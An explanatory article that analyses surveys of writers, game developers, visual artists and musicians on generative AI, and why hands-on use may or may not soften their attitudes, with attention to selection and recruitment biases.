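# Generative AI and creative professionals: how hands-on use changes attitudes, and why resistance can persist

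## What is meant by familiarity, attitude and resistance

Creative professionals are divided over generative AI, software that produces text, images, music, video or code on request, and surveys conflict on whether knowing the tools better makes people like them more. Gotham Ghostwriters' *A.I. and the Writing Profession* (2025) reports that writers' opinion of AI "depends almost entirely on how much they use it". But GDC concluded from the yearly survey behind its *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026) that the more game professionals know about generative AI, the less they like it.

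The findings of both surveys can be true because they measure familiarity and attitudes differently. Gotham Ghostwriters, a ghostwriting agency, surveyed 1,481 working writers once and compared heavy users of AI with people who hardly use it. GDC, which runs the Game Developers Conference, asked more than 2,300 people in the games business what AI is doing to their industry. The share of negative answers rose again, and GDC took this as a sign that people dislike AI more as they learn more about it, though its chapter on AI includes no question about how much respondents know. So the writers' survey uses hours of use as a proxy for familiarity, and GDC uses the passing of time. The writers' report also combines hopes and worries into a single score, while GDC's headline result comes from one question about the industry.

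Familiarity with generative AI can mean having read about the tools, seen their output, or worked with them. A novelist may know the copyright lawsuits in detail and never have used a chatbot, while a copywriter may draft with one every morning and have no idea what the model was trained on. "Experience" is also ambiguous. In *Adoption Attitudes toward Generative AI in the Game Development Industry*, a study of 175 participants, Sikorski, Matulewski and Czerwonka (2026) report that professionals with little experience have the most negative attitudes and that attitudes turn positive after about five years, but those are years of work in the industry, not years of using the tools.

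### What the tools do

Creative professionals mostly use generative AI early in a project. *Perceptions and integration of generative artificial intelligence in creative practices and industries* (Tsao, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 57 papers on visual art, writing, performance and architecture and found that in every field the tools help much more with the concept than with the finished work. Gotham Ghostwriters found that 68% of writers who use AI brainstorm with it and 63% have it produce text that they then edit, but only 7% publish its text without much editing. Among game workers who use AI, 81% use it for research or brainstorming and 19% use it to make assets, the pictures, models and sounds that go into a game.

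Automatic features are much older than this. Background removal, which cuts a figure out of a photograph, decides which pixels to keep and adds none. Photoshop's content-aware fill, which dates from 2010, does add pixels where the user has deleted something, but it takes them from the rest of the picture. In both cases the raw material is the artist's own file. A generative model composes new material from patterns it learned in large collections of existing work. That is why it can start from a blank page, and also why people ask whose work it learned from and on what terms. (Present-day background removal often runs on trained models as well, but what the user gets back is still a piece of the user's photograph.)

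In practice, the line between generative AI and other software is not always clear. Adobe offers Generative Fill and content-aware fill in the same program. Tsao and colleagues list the music program LALAL.AI among the new tools, although it splits a recording into voice and instruments, which is closer to background removal than to composing. Gotham Ghostwriters counted the editing program Grammarly as an AI tool. Two writers with the same software could therefore give opposite answers when asked whether they use AI.

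### Four objects of an attitude

Researchers who study the uptake of technology tend to divide an attitude by its ingredients. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User Attitudes Toward GenAI*, which covers 243 studies, distinguish beliefs about a tool (is it useful, is it easy), feelings towards it (trust, satisfaction) and the intention to use or recommend it. For creative professionals it matters at least as much what the attitude is about. There are four candidates, and surveys often merge them:

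- one's own use: whether the tool helps in one's own work, and whether one wants to go on with it
- the output: whether the text, pictures or sound are any good
- the profession: what AI does to jobs, fees and the standing of the trade
- the making of the models: whether companies may train them on creators' work without consent, credit or payment (the training-data objection)

Marta, an invented illustrator, paints covers for crime novels. She uses an image generator most days to try out compositions, and she would miss it. She finds its pictures competent but too alike, good enough for a sketch but not for a jacket. She thinks AI is bad for illustrators, because two of her publishers now make their cheaper covers in-house. She also regards it as theft that companies trained the models on covers like hers without asking. A researcher would class her as an enthusiast after asking how often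 she uses AI, but as an opponent after asking what it is doing to her industry. If a better model comes out, she will probably think more highly of the pictures, and for that reason may think AI is worse for illustrators.

Among the most advanced users in the writers' survey, 92% said that AI makes them more productive, and 61% were very or extremely concerned that models learn from copyrighted text without permission, so at least 53% held both opinions.

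Resistance is an equally loose word, which can mean a negative judgement, a refusal to use the tools, or action against them, such as a lawsuit or a strike. Marta judges the tools negatively but still uses them. Her case is close to reluctant adoption, which means using a tool one dislikes because employers, clients or competitors make it hard to refuse. A senior visual artist in Ukraine gave GDC an extreme example: "AI is theft. I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired." Under the three-part definition of Chen and colleagues, this artist's firm intention to keep using the tool would count towards a favourable attitude.

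### Why use might soften opinion

The mere-exposure effect is one reason to expect attitudes to improve with familiarity. Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, proposed that repeated contact with a thing is enough to make people like it better. "Mere" exposure means only that the person can perceive the thing; it need not be useful or bring any reward. In his first experiment, 72 people read invented "Turkish" words aloud from cards, some words once and others up to 25 times. He then told them that the words were adjectives and had them guess, on a seven-point scale, whether each meant something good or bad. Which words appeared often varied between participants, so that differences between the words themselves would not explain the results. All twelve words got better ratings from people who had read them more often. When he repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters,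 which participants only looked at, the result held for all but one character.

The ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of showings, so going from one showing to ten raises them as much as going from ten to a hundred. If the curve holds at higher numbers, somebody who has already seen a thousand AI pictures would gain less than half a per cent as much from ten more as from going from one to ten. Creative professionals would therefore be expected to warm to the look of AI work early and then level off, and most illustrators have probably already seen a thousand AI pictures.

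Zajonc (2001) later called the effect robust across cultures, species and kinds of stimulus, but his own laboratory had already found a limit to it. In *Exposure Effects and Associative Learning*, Zajonc, Markus and Wilson (1974) showed 96 students portrait photographs of unknown men. Students who were told only at the outset that the men were criminals gave lower ratings, but their ratings still rose with repetition. Other students were told the same and also heard a recorded voice name a crime (arson, blackmail, forgery) every time a face appeared. These students rated a man as less good and honest the more often they saw him, but also as more handsome.

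Something similar could happen to an artist who thinks of unpaid training data whenever she sees an AI picture. She could come to like the pictures more while judging their origin more harshly. This is only an analogy, because seeing two-second slides of strangers is very different from dealing with a tool that someone's income depends on.

According to the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis published in 1989, whether people take up software for work depends on two beliefs: perceived usefulness, the belief that it will improve their job performance, and perceived ease of use, the belief that using it will take little effort. These beliefs shape people's attitude towards using the software, which leads to an intention to use it and then to actual use. Chen and colleagues pooled 163 studies of generative AI and found that perceived usefulness clearly predicted the intention to use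 it (a coefficient of 0.32), while perceived ease of use (0.18) did not meet the strict significance threshold they had set.

In this model, hands-on use gives people evidence about how easy and useful a tool is. An illustrator who spends a month with a generator learns how to phrase her requests, so using it takes less effort. Her attitude toward using it then improves if the pictures save her time and worsens if they don't. People who expect practice to win artists over tend to overlook the second outcome.

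### What the two theories leave out

Neither theory easily accounts for the opinion that a tool is useful but morally wrong. An artist can learn in an afternoon whether an image generator draws well, but using it won't tell her whether the company paid anyone for the training data. Practice should therefore change opinions about the tool and its output, in either direction. It could also weaken a moral objection, because people are good at finding excuses for what they already do, but that would be a different mechanism from the ones Zajonc and Davis described.

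Pay is missing too, and perceived usefulness may even be a misleading guide to it. A generator that does in an hour what used to take Marta a day is useful to her, but it is equally useful to the publisher, who used to pay her for the day and may now pay her less.

When people are required to use a technology, their use of it no longer depends on their attitude. In Davis's acceptance model, people use technology they think well of. In a Gotham Ghostwriters survey, however, 14% of writers in companies and larger agencies said their managers had required them to use AI, and another 19% said their managers had suggested it. A successor to Davis's model, the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, adds the influence of other people. This covers pressure from a manager, but only as one more reason for adopting, so the theory does little to distinguish an employee who gives in from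 one who was keen.

### What a study needs before it can show that use changed a mind

Most studies of attitudes to generative AI are cross-sectional surveys, which question people only once. Such a survey can show that users like AI more than non-users do, but not whether they liked it before they used it. Zajonc had the same difficulty with evidence that people prefer common things. People may like roses because so many are grown, or they may grow so many because they like them. Writers who already had a favorable view of AI were more likely to start using it, and this selection effect alone would create a gap in attitudes between users and non-users. To rule it out, a researcher would have to know what users thought of AI before they began. Asking them to remember is a weak substitute, since people who have changed their habits may well misremember their old opinions.

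In a repeated survey, different people answer the same question in different years. It can show that opinion in a trade has moved, provided that the wording and the mix of respondents stay the same. Suppose 60% of artists and 20% of executives think AI is bad for their industry. A sample that is half artists gives 40%. If next year's sample is three-quarters artists, it gives 50%, even though nobody has changed their mind. GDC altered its questionnaire and widened its reach for 2026, and warns that reliable comparisons between years won't be possible until 2027. Gotham Ghostwriters is also repeating its survey of writers, as the *AI and the Writing Profession Survey 2026* (2026), with results due in early 2027. Even a perfect repeated survey cannot show whether the people who took up the tools are the people whose opinion moved.

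Tracking how attitudes change with use takes a panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly. Chen and colleagues point out that a user's early curiosity may turn into dependence or resistance after long use, and only a panel study can record that change as it happens. The study has to measure both use and opinion in every round and keep following people who lose interest or leave the trade. It also needs a comparison group of people who did not take up the tools, because news about AI reaches users and non-users alike. If users' ratings rise by 0.8 points over a year and non-users' by 0.6, use itself can account for about 0.2 points.

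The clearest way to test whether using a tool changes attitudes is an experiment in which researchers randomly assign who gets the tool and ask for opinions before and after. Trials with artists often have no control group, and a session of an hour or two with no fee at stake is weak evidence about the profession. Researchers can learn from interviews why someone who uses the tool daily still objects to it, but not how common such people are.

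Peer judgement is the approval or disapproval that colleagues and audiences show towards a person known to use AI. It needs its own experiments, such as ones that show people the same work with and without an AI label. It also distorts the other evidence. A game designer in California told GDC that they kept all their AI use secret for fear of backlash. If many people do the same, surveys miss some users, probably the more uneasy ones, and so make users look keener on AI than they are.

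## Surveys that compare users with non-users

Business author Josh Bernoff designed the writers' survey for Gotham Ghostwriters and collected the answers online in August and September 2025. He analysed 1,190 writing professionals (journalists, copywriters, ghostwriters, editors and others) separately from 291 fiction authors, because novelists earn their money differently. He sorted the professionals into four classes by how often they use AI and for how many kinds of task. Advanced users work with it daily and use it for at least six kinds of task every week. Basic users use it for three to five kinds a week. Dabblers use it at least sometimes, but for no more than two kinds of task a week. Non-users use it rarely or never.

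| | Advanced | Basic | Dabbler | Non-user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of writing professionals | 15% | 17% | 29% | 39% |
| Call AI a positive force for the profession | 57% | 45% | 25% | 3% |
| Very or extremely concerned about training on copyrighted text without permission | 61% | 64% | 83% | 94% |
| Expect fewer opportunities for writers in five years | 51% | 67% | 76% | 82% |
| Have considered giving up writing or editing because of AI | 22% | 27% | 26% | 24% |
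| Median income | $120,100 | $100,000 | $101,200 | $73,400 |

Bernoff also gave every respondent one score for use and another for attitude. The two scores correlate at 0.7, where 1 would mean that attitude rises in perfect step with use, so differences in use go with about half of the variation in attitude. That is a very strong relationship for an opinion survey. But the heaviest users are only the least negative people in a mostly negative trade. Just 13% of respondents, about 190 people, had a net positive attitude score, and there are about 380 advanced and basic users among the professionals. So about half of these heavier users, at the least, came out neutral or negative. (The questionnaire probably pulls scores down a little, since it listed eight worries about AI and fewer points in its favour.)

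Users and non-users share many worries. Among all the professionals, 91% are very or extremely concerned about hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), as are 80% of advanced users. Overall, 81% are very or extremely concerned about models learning from copyrighted text without permission. Most advanced users also worry that AI makes writing blander (63%) and that executives are laying off writers because they think AI can replace them (62%). More advanced users expect opportunities for writers to shrink (51%) than to grow (36%). Thoughts of leaving the trade hardly vary with use.

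Users and non-users differ most on labelling. Only 25% of advanced users think that writers should always label content made with the help of AI, against 91% of non-users. For content that AI generated outright, the figures are 55% and 97%. Bernoff (2025), in *What attitudes are different between AI users and nonusers?*, says the gap exists because users have learned many ways to use AI that leave the writing their own, such as checking a draft for flaws, while non-users see little difference between help and replacement. The gap may also reflect the greater burden on advanced users, who would have to label nearly everything they sell.

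Fiction authors are more divided. Almost half (49%) never use AI, while 35% use it at least weekly. Of those who use it at least sometimes, 87% report higher productivity. About six in ten of these users call AI a positive force for the profession, compared with 1% of the other authors. Every fiction author in the non-user group called it unfair that companies train AI on their work without permission, compared with fewer than half of the users.

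### Non-users who have tried AI

The label "non-user" is misleading. The group makes up 39% of professionals: 22% who never use AI and 17% who use it rarely. More than two in five "non-users" therefore have some hands-on experience. One of the rare users, a copy editor, called the tools "unreliable, incomplete, and facile" after testing them a few times. That opinion came from use, but it is counted in the comparison as a non-user's.

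The published figures do not separate these two groups, but they limit how favourable the rare users can be. Only 3% of the whole class call AI a positive force. Even if all of them were rare users, about 7% of rare users would be favourable, compared with 25% of the dabblers. So however the 3% divides, people who have tried AI but made little use of it are almost as negative as the class as a whole. Some may be beginners, but many probably tried a tool, disliked it or disapproved of it, and left it alone.

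This weakens an argument that Bernoff draws from the gap. He writes that people who don't use AI at all are badly placed to decide how writers should use it, and he worries that many of the people who will regulate it are among them. A reader who doesn't use AI agreed in a comment on his post, reasoning that users have worked both with AI and without it. The argument is fair when applied to people who have never opened a chatbot, but those who tried AI and gave up have also worked both ways, and their low opinions are counted with those of the non-users.

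### How selection alone can produce the gap

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 writers, 400 favour AI and 600 don't. When a new AI tool comes out, 80% of those who favour AI take it up (320 people), and so do 30% of the others (180 people), perhaps because a client asked them to. If nobody changes their mind, 320 of the 500 users (64%) favour AI, compared with 80 of the 500 non-users (16%). A survey taken at this point would find a 48-percentage-point gap between users and non-users, even though using the tool changed no one's opinion.

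The gap grows if dissatisfied users stop using the tool. Suppose 100 of the 180 sceptical users find it as bad as they expected and drop it. That leaves 400 users, 80% of them favourable, and 600 non-users, 13% of them favourable. The gap is now 67 points, although nobody has changed their mind.

In the real survey, about 245 of every 1,000 writing professionals call AI a positive force, and about 235 of those 245 use it at least sometimes. The other 755 are split almost evenly between users and non-users. If no writer had ever changed their mind, then 95% of the favourable writers and half of the rest must have started using AI. Those rates are believable, because nearly everybody who likes a cheap and widely available tool will use it, and many people who don't like it have managers or clients who do. The survey therefore gives no reason to prefer the explanation that using AI made people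 more favourable to it, though this doesn't prove that selection produced the gap.

The income gap between users and non-users is also hard to attribute to AI. The median advanced user earns 64% more than the median non-user, and Gotham Ghostwriters advises writers who use AI less to lean into the opportunities it seems to be creating. The survey has some evidence that AI affects income. Among freelancers and people in small agencies, 25% of advanced users said that AI had raised their income, against 1% of non-users, though another 31% of advanced users said that AI had lowered it. But the medians compare people in different trades. Two thirds of copy editors are non-users, against 27% of content marketing writers, who produce articles and posts that promote a company. If marketing pays better than copy editing, some of the income gap existed before chatbots. Income also does not rise steadily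 with use, since dabblers earn slightly more than basic users, who do more with AI. And a writer with money and steady clients can more easily spend a month learning a new tool.

People's circumstances may affect both whether they use AI and what they think of it. The Strategic National Arts Alumni Project (SNAAP), a research group at the University of Texas at Austin, found signs of this in a late 2025 survey of more than 2,000 arts and design graduates from over 100 American colleges and universities. According to Creative Bloq's *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?*, uptake depended on how digital a person's work already was, and the film SNAAP made from the survey suggests that uptake is also higher among people who can "afford the risk". The project's researchers ask who has the time, trust, training and working conditions to make AI useful. If such conditions lead people to use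 AI and also give them less to fear from it, users will be more favourable than non-users even if using AI doesn't change their opinions and prior opinions don't affect who uses it.

### People who use AI and disapprove of it

In the same SNAAP survey, 90% of respondents were sceptical about AI-generated output and 52% used AI professionally, so at least four out of five users were sceptical. Hyperallergic's *In a New Documentary, Artists Get Candid About AI* (2026) reports that the scepticism includes concerns about the environment, copyright and privacy. The 90% figure therefore combines doubts about the output, which using AI could change, with objections to how companies make and run the models.

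Adobe, which sells generative tools to designers, photographers and video editors, took a more optimistic view of a similar mixture. For Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026), published in June, it surveyed nearly 2,000 creative professionals and independent creators in the United States, Britain and Japan, and sorted them into four groups by their attitudes to AI, their use of it and their feelings about it:

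- "AI Champions" (25%), of whom 85% are excited about AI and 47% use it every day
- the "Pragmatic Middle" (41%), who mostly use it weekly and are open to it without being convinced
- "Enthusiastic Converts" (24%), of whom 58% are excited and 32% use it daily
- "Deliberate Skeptics" (10%), of whom 4% use it daily and 56% say it has been negative for their work

Adobe grouped respondents by both attitude and use, so it would be circular to cite the groups as evidence that use and enthusiasm go together. The name "Enthusiastic Converts" also goes beyond the data. Adobe writes that this group's support seems to come from experience rather than instinct, but the report doesn't show what these people thought before they used AI, so they may not have changed their minds.

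In the middle group, 79% say AI has made their work more efficient and 67% say it has made it better, yet only 27% are excited about AI. And 92% think companies shouldn't train AI on artists' work without consent, compared with 97% of the skeptics. So in Adobe's sample, people who get on with the tools object to this training almost as often as people who avoid them. Adobe concludes that enthusiasm and concern can go together, which is notable because the company has an interest in people being enthusiastic. The 86% figure for people who say AI has been positive for their work needs care, because the full report gives it for the middle group and Adobe's web summary gives it for all respondents.

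Adobe also ended the survey for anyone who said at the start that they were not at all familiar with AI. This makes sense if the aim is to learn what people with some knowledge of AI think, but it means that the 10% of skeptics are a share of that group only, and the study can't compare them with people unfamiliar with AI. Nearly half of these skeptics have worked for more than ten years, and Adobe describes their resistance as protective rather than uninformed.

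For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 people who earn money from visual art, including illustrators, graphic designers, 3D artists and tattooists. Of these, 99% dislike generative AI, 92% strongly, and 85% never use it in their work. Nearly all of the 15% who do use it must also dislike it, since at most 1% of the sample doesn't. These users often explained that an employer had pressed them to use it, or that a client had sent them AI images to work from.

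Some of these artists had tried the tools when they first came out. One illustrator and designer could not get usable still images or short animations from them. Another tried the image generators NightCafe and Midjourney while both were still in testing, and stopped after learning that the companies had used artists' pictures without permission. The technology acceptance model predicts the first artist's decision, because the tool was not useful, but not the second's.

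The same survey is relevant to the mere exposure effect. Of the artists surveyed, 45% come across AI images in their practice every day and another 25% do so weekly. If repeated contact were enough to make artists accept generative AI, we would expect more than 1% to be at least neutral. However, Jiang and colleagues asked about generative AI in general, not whether artists had come to find the images more pleasing, which is the kind of change Zajonc's experiments tested.

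Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld tried to measure such mixed feelings directly instead of putting them on one scale from liking to disliking. Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026), in *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*, surveyed 403 professional writers and scored each on two separate attitudes. Collaboration means treating AI as a partner in the work, and rivalry means treating it as an opponent that one wants to beat. They then grouped the writers by whether they were high or low on each:

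| | Low collaboration | High collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Low rivalry | 65 writers | 108 writers |
| High rivalry | 84 writers | 146 writers |

The largest group is high on both. A single question about whether AI is good or bad would put these 146 writers somewhere in the middle, next to the 65 who feel little either way, though they have very different relations to it. Writers high on both attitudes reported more effort to keep up their skills than the other groups did, while those high on collaboration alone reported the highest productivity and were the most satisfied with their jobs. (The grouping is somewhat forced. Three groups fitted the data slightly better than four, and the researchers kept four because their theory called for them.)

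The 84 writers with high rivalry and low collaboration use AI least in their work and rate its abilities lowest, but they report more experience with it than the writers who are low on both. NYU Tandon's *Rivalry and Collaboration Attitudes* (2026), the university's summary of the study, interprets this as writers studying their competitor. That may be right, but the survey results would look the same if they had tried AI, come to see it as a threat and stopped using it. Poets and authors are more common in the high-rivalry groups, and technical and business writers are more common in the high-collaboration groups.

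The collaboration measure may also capture some reluctant adoption. One of its three statements is "To achieve positive results in work, I must collaborate with Generative AI." A copywriter whose agency requires AI could strongly agree with that and still resent having to use it. Of the four groups, the one high on both rivalry and collaboration has the largest share of writers whose workplace policy encourages AI (59%). The group with high rivalry and low collaboration has the largest share whose workplace discourages it (23%). Workplace policy may therefore partly explain which writers count as "collaborators".

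### What recruitment does to the answers

Adobe found that 42% of American illustrators and artists are excited about AI and 25% are sceptical or against it. Jiang and colleagues found that 99% of their sample, which includes many illustrators, dislike it. Illustrators' views cannot have changed that much in the months between the two surveys, and the questions are too similar to explain the gap, so much of it must come from who answered.

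A research company did the fieldwork for Adobe's survey, which excluded people with no familiarity with AI. Jiang, a professional illustrator and researcher, found 35 participants through flyers at an artists' convention and through trusted artists, and the other 343 through online communities, beginning with artists in his own network. He and his colleagues asked the online volunteers for evidence such as a portfolio, so there is little doubt that they are professional artists, but that does not make them typical of artists. The invitation described a study of AI's impact on the workplace, and the researchers warn that this could attract people with strong and negative views. Participants were not paid, so strong feelings were one of the better reasons to take part.

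Neutral wording may not be enough to solve this. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, asked for attitudes "positive or negative" in its call for participants to attract both supporters and opponents, but most of the volunteers were opponents. The typical participant never used generative AI and disliked it. The researchers point out that transgender, non-binary and disabled people in the United States view AI more negatively than other groups do, so the volunteers may be more typical of queer artists than they seem. Two thirds of the artists in the survey by Jiang and colleagues identify as LGBTQ+, which could also account for some of the 99%.

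Paid panels have the opposite bias. Varanasi and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. They used a preliminary questionnaire to make sure they included writers with both negative and positive views, but they still warn that Prolific tends to attract people who favour AI. Bernoff's writers came through Gotham's own network and through writers' associations and newsletters, including the American Society of Journalists and Authors and Grammar Girl. It is hard to guess whether that tilts the sample for or against AI.

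The effect is easiest to see in music, because several organisations asked musicians much the same thing: whether they had used AI. LANDR sells an automatic service for mastering, the final adjustment of a recording's sound before release. LANDR (2025) describes its survey as one of 1,241 music makers from its own community, taken in a single week in the autumn of 2025. Moises, whose app can separate a song into its instruments, surveyed 1,525 musicians and found about 80% of them through Moises itself. Rights societies, which collect royalties for songwriters and composers, surveyed their members. ArtistDirect's *AI Music Adoption Among Musicians* (2026) sets the results side by side:

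| Who asked | Whom they asked | Respondents | Have used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LANDR | its own users | 1,241 | 87% |
| Moises | mostly its own users | 1,525 | 67% |
| Teosto | Finnish rights holders | 1,108 | 47% |
| APRA AMCOS | Australian and New Zealand rights holders | 4,274 | 38% |
| SGAE | Spanish rights holders | 1,257 | 34% |

An earlier survey for the German and French societies, GEMA and SACEM, found that 29% used AI. Taken alone, the LANDR survey suggests that nearly every musician uses AI, while the rights societies' surveys suggest a third to a half do.

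Recruitment explains only part of the difference between the APRA AMCOS and LANDR figures. APRA AMCOS asked about 2024, and use has probably grown since. The meaning of "using AI" also varies. A musician who has mastered one track with LANDR's service could truthfully say that she has used AI in her music, and she would be more likely than other musicians to take part in a LANDR survey. Rekkerd's *LANDR study uncovers how 87% of musicians really use AI* reports that only 29% of LANDR's respondents use song generators, mostly to make parts of songs. 6AM Group's *87% of Musicians Report Using AI* gives 51% for beginners and 25% for professionals. So if "AI" means software that composes, about a quarter of LANDR's professional respondents use it, compared with the headline figure of 87%.

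Tracklib, a company that licenses existing recordings for producers to reuse in new music, published a survey weeks after LANDR's. *Global study reveals music producers are rejecting AI* (2025) reports that 32% of 1,734 producers use AI tools and 6% use generative ones. Each company's result suits its business. Tracklib's title also overstates its figures, since 38% of the producers are against AI, 17% are for it, and 45% are neutral. These figures imply that at least 15% of the producers, nearly half of those who use AI, use it without being in favour of it.

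Recruitment can distort the gap between users and non-users as well as the number of users. Suppose that, among the 1,000 imagined writers before anyone drops the tool, half of the keen users and half of the sceptical non-users answer a survey because they feel strongly about AI. Only a quarter of the sceptical users and favourable non-users respond. The survey then reaches 160 favourable and 45 unfavourable users, and 20 favourable and 210 unfavourable non-users. Among these respondents, 78% of users and 9% of non-users favour AI, when the true figures are 64% and 16%. Such a survey tends to miss sceptical users, who matter most for the question of whether use changes minds.

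### What the gap can and cannot show

Users can be much more favourable than non-users even if use has worsened opinions. Suppose that 50 of the 320 keen users in the example become disillusioned after a few months but keep using the tool because their clients expect it. Use has then made opinion worse, but a survey of these writers would still find 54% of users favourable, against 16% of non-users.

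The effect of use could be larger than the gap in attitudes between users and non-users. Selection inflates the gap when people who already like AI choose to use it, but managers can also require sceptics to use it. If managers made 100 of the sceptical non-users adopt the tool, the gap would shrink from 48 points to 33 with no change in anyone's opinion, and the same shift could hide a real improvement among other users. Bernoff's survey includes both people who chose AI and people whose managers required or suggested it. Comparing their attitudes would be a useful first check, although the two groups also differ in trade and employer.

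Unlike the yearly game industry survey, a panel study follows the same people over time, so it can help show whether using AI changed their attitudes or whether people who already favored AI were more likely to use it. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) is a panel study of Chinese painters.

Comparing users with non-users can test the claim that objections come from unfamiliarity. If that were the main source, people who know the tools well should mostly have stopped objecting, whatever they thought at the start. The writers' survey is consistent with this for some opinions, since more than half of advanced users call AI a positive force for the profession. It is not consistent with this for the training-data objection. Non-users and advanced users differ by 33 points on that objection, and selection probably accounts for some of the gap. But even if hands-on use accounts for all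 of it, three in five advanced users still share the concern.

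## Yearly surveys of the game industry, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, GDC has asked game professionals in its yearly survey how generative AI affects their industry. Different people answer each year, so the surveys do not track individuals. Over this period, the tools improved and spread, but opinion of them fell.

| Report | Respondents | Use AI themselves | Positive for the industry | Mixed | Negative |
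|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | over 3,000 | 31% | 21% | 57% | 18% |
| 2025 | over 3,000 | 36% | 13% | 51% | 30% |
| January 2026 | over 2,300 | 36% | 7% | 30% | 52% |
| November 2026 | over 2,600 | 40% | 8% | 35% | 55% |

The older figures come from GDC's *2024 State of the Game Industry* (2024) and *2025 State of the Game Industry* (2025), and the latest from GamesRadar+'s *More game devs are using gen AI compared to last year*. There are two reports for 2026 because GDC moved publication from the start of the year to the end (Takahashi, 2026, *GDC survey captures changing game professional views of AI adoption*). People answered the surveys shortly before the reports came out, in October 2023 for the 2024 report, when ChatGPT was less than a year old, and in November and December 2025 for the January 2026 report.

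### How far the years can be compared

GDC has warned that survey results cannot be reliably compared between years until 2027 because it redesigned the survey. Its January 2026 report still shows the results for 2024, 2025 and 2026 side by side in one chart.

The question's wording had already changed before the redesign. For the 2024 report, GDC asked what impact generative AI *will have* on the industry, and for the next two reports it asked what impact the technology *is having*. Someone who expected good effects in the long run but had so far seen only bad ones could truthfully answer "positive" to the first question and "negative" to the second. The change of tense may account for part of the rise in negative answers from 18% to 30%, but it can't account for the rise from 30% to 52%, because GDC used the same words for both of those reports.

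For the January 2026 report, though, GDC changed how it ran the survey and whom it recruited. In GamesBeat's *State of Game Industry survey sheds light on layoffs*, project leader Beth Elderkin describes a new survey platform that chooses each person's questions by job, country and employment status. GDC also sought out more investors, marketers and support staff, and more people outside the United States. The question about jobs seems to have changed too. The job percentages add up to 200% in the 2025 report, because people could tick several jobs, but to 99% in the January 2026 report. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the newer sample contains more artists or fewer.

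The results by role give a rough estimate of how much the mix of jobs in the sample could affect the overall figure. In January 2026, 64% of visual and technical artists called the impact of AI negative, as did 63% of game designers and writers and 59% of programmers. Together these groups made up 55% of the sample, and 62% of them were negative. Since the figure for the whole sample was 52%, about 40% of everyone else (producers, business staff, marketers, testers and so on) must have been negative. Replacing ten in every hundred respondents with people from the other group would therefore change the overall figure by about two points. Even a sample with no artists, designers, writers or programmers would have been about ten points more negative than the whole 2025 sample, so a different mix of jobs can't have caused the whole rise and probably caused little of it.

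Other changes in the mix of respondents are harder to rule out. Elderkin told Takahashi that people in Asia have different views from those in North America and Europe, but the January report doesn't break down this opinion by country. The new respondents may also differ from the old ones in ways other than job or country, such as how angry they were when invited. GDC's three-point margin of error accounts only for chance, not for who chose to take part.

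The November 2026 report allows a better comparison because it is the first to follow the redesign. Opinion seems to have stopped falling in 2026, at a very low level. Among respondents who gave one of the three main answers, the negative share was 58% in January and 56% in November, while the positive share stayed at 8%. Among all respondents, the negative share rose from 52% to 55%, but the share who gave none of the three main answers fell from 11% to 2%. The comparison is imperfect because 63% of the November respondents live in the United States, up from 54%, although GDC had again tried to make the survey more global.

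### Does knowing more mean liking less?

GDC remarked that game professionals like generative AI less the more they know about it, but it did not base this on any measure of knowledge. It did ask whether respondents use the tools, which allows a partial test of the claim.

Personal use was 36% in both the 2025 report and January 2026, while negative answers rose by 22 points, so growth in the number of users can't explain why opinion worsened that year. The two questions about use differ slightly, because GDC used to ask whether people's companies used the tools, with "I use them" as one of the answers, and now asks people whether they use them in their job. Those who already used the tools may have used them more and liked them less, or people may have learned about AI from news, colleagues and bad products without using it. GDC's remark could be true in either case.

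Comparing the opinions of users and non-users would test GDC's remark. GDC asked the same people about both use and opinion, but its January report doesn't break down opinion by use, and the totals can't settle the question. Out of every 100 respondents, 36 use AI and 52 think it is bad for the industry. If all 36 users are among the 52, every user is negative and only a quarter of non-users are. If no users are among them, 81% of non-users are negative. GDC's remark about use would be right in the first case and very wrong in the second.

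The positive answers are more informative because there are so few of them. In the January 2026 report, only 7 respondents in 100 called the effect of AI positive, while 36 in 100 were users. Even if all 7 were users, they would make up only about a fifth of users, so at least four in five did not call AI good for the industry, whatever it did for their own work. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 68% for the 2024 report and 36% for 2025. These limits can fall without the true share falling. But the 2026 limit does rule out the hopeful reading that users are content and the complaints come from everyone else.

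The GDC users' views are far less favourable than those of the advanced users in Bernoff's survey of writers. The comparison is loose, because those writers work with AI every day and a GDC user may open ChatGPT once a month.

The pattern across jobs does not fit GDC's remark. Business professionals use AI more than most other groups (58%), and 19% of people in business operations and services call its effect positive, nearly three times the average. Executives are equally favourable, and 47% of upper managers use AI, compared with 29% of people below them. GDC's small separate survey of teachers and students shows a similar pattern. Among teachers, 58% use AI and most call its effect mixed, while among students, 39% use it and most call its effect negative.

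This doesn't show that using AI makes people favourable to it. Suppose 16 of 100 artists and 44 of 100 business staff use AI, the rates GDC found in its 2024 report. Suppose also that 64% of the artists and 30% of the business staff (a figure chosen for illustration) are negative about AI, whether or not they use it. Then 39% of all users are negative, compared with 50% of non-users. The gap exists only because business staff are both more likely to use AI and less likely to be negative about it. Comparing jobs can't remove that difference, which is similar to the selection effect among writers.

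Business staff also have a reason to be less worried. Emails are a small part of a finance manager's job, so she gives up little by having ChatGPT tidy them, while similar tools could do the work a concept artist is hired for.

### Opponents among the users

GDC also asked what considerations or values guide people's decisions about using generative AI, and more than 1,600 people wrote an answer. GDC analysed the answers with its own internal AI tool and found that about 30% opposed any use at all, which is about 480 people, or a fifth of the whole sample. The most common objections were the source of the training data, energy consumption and the risk to jobs. Using a tool more doesn't directly address any of these objections.

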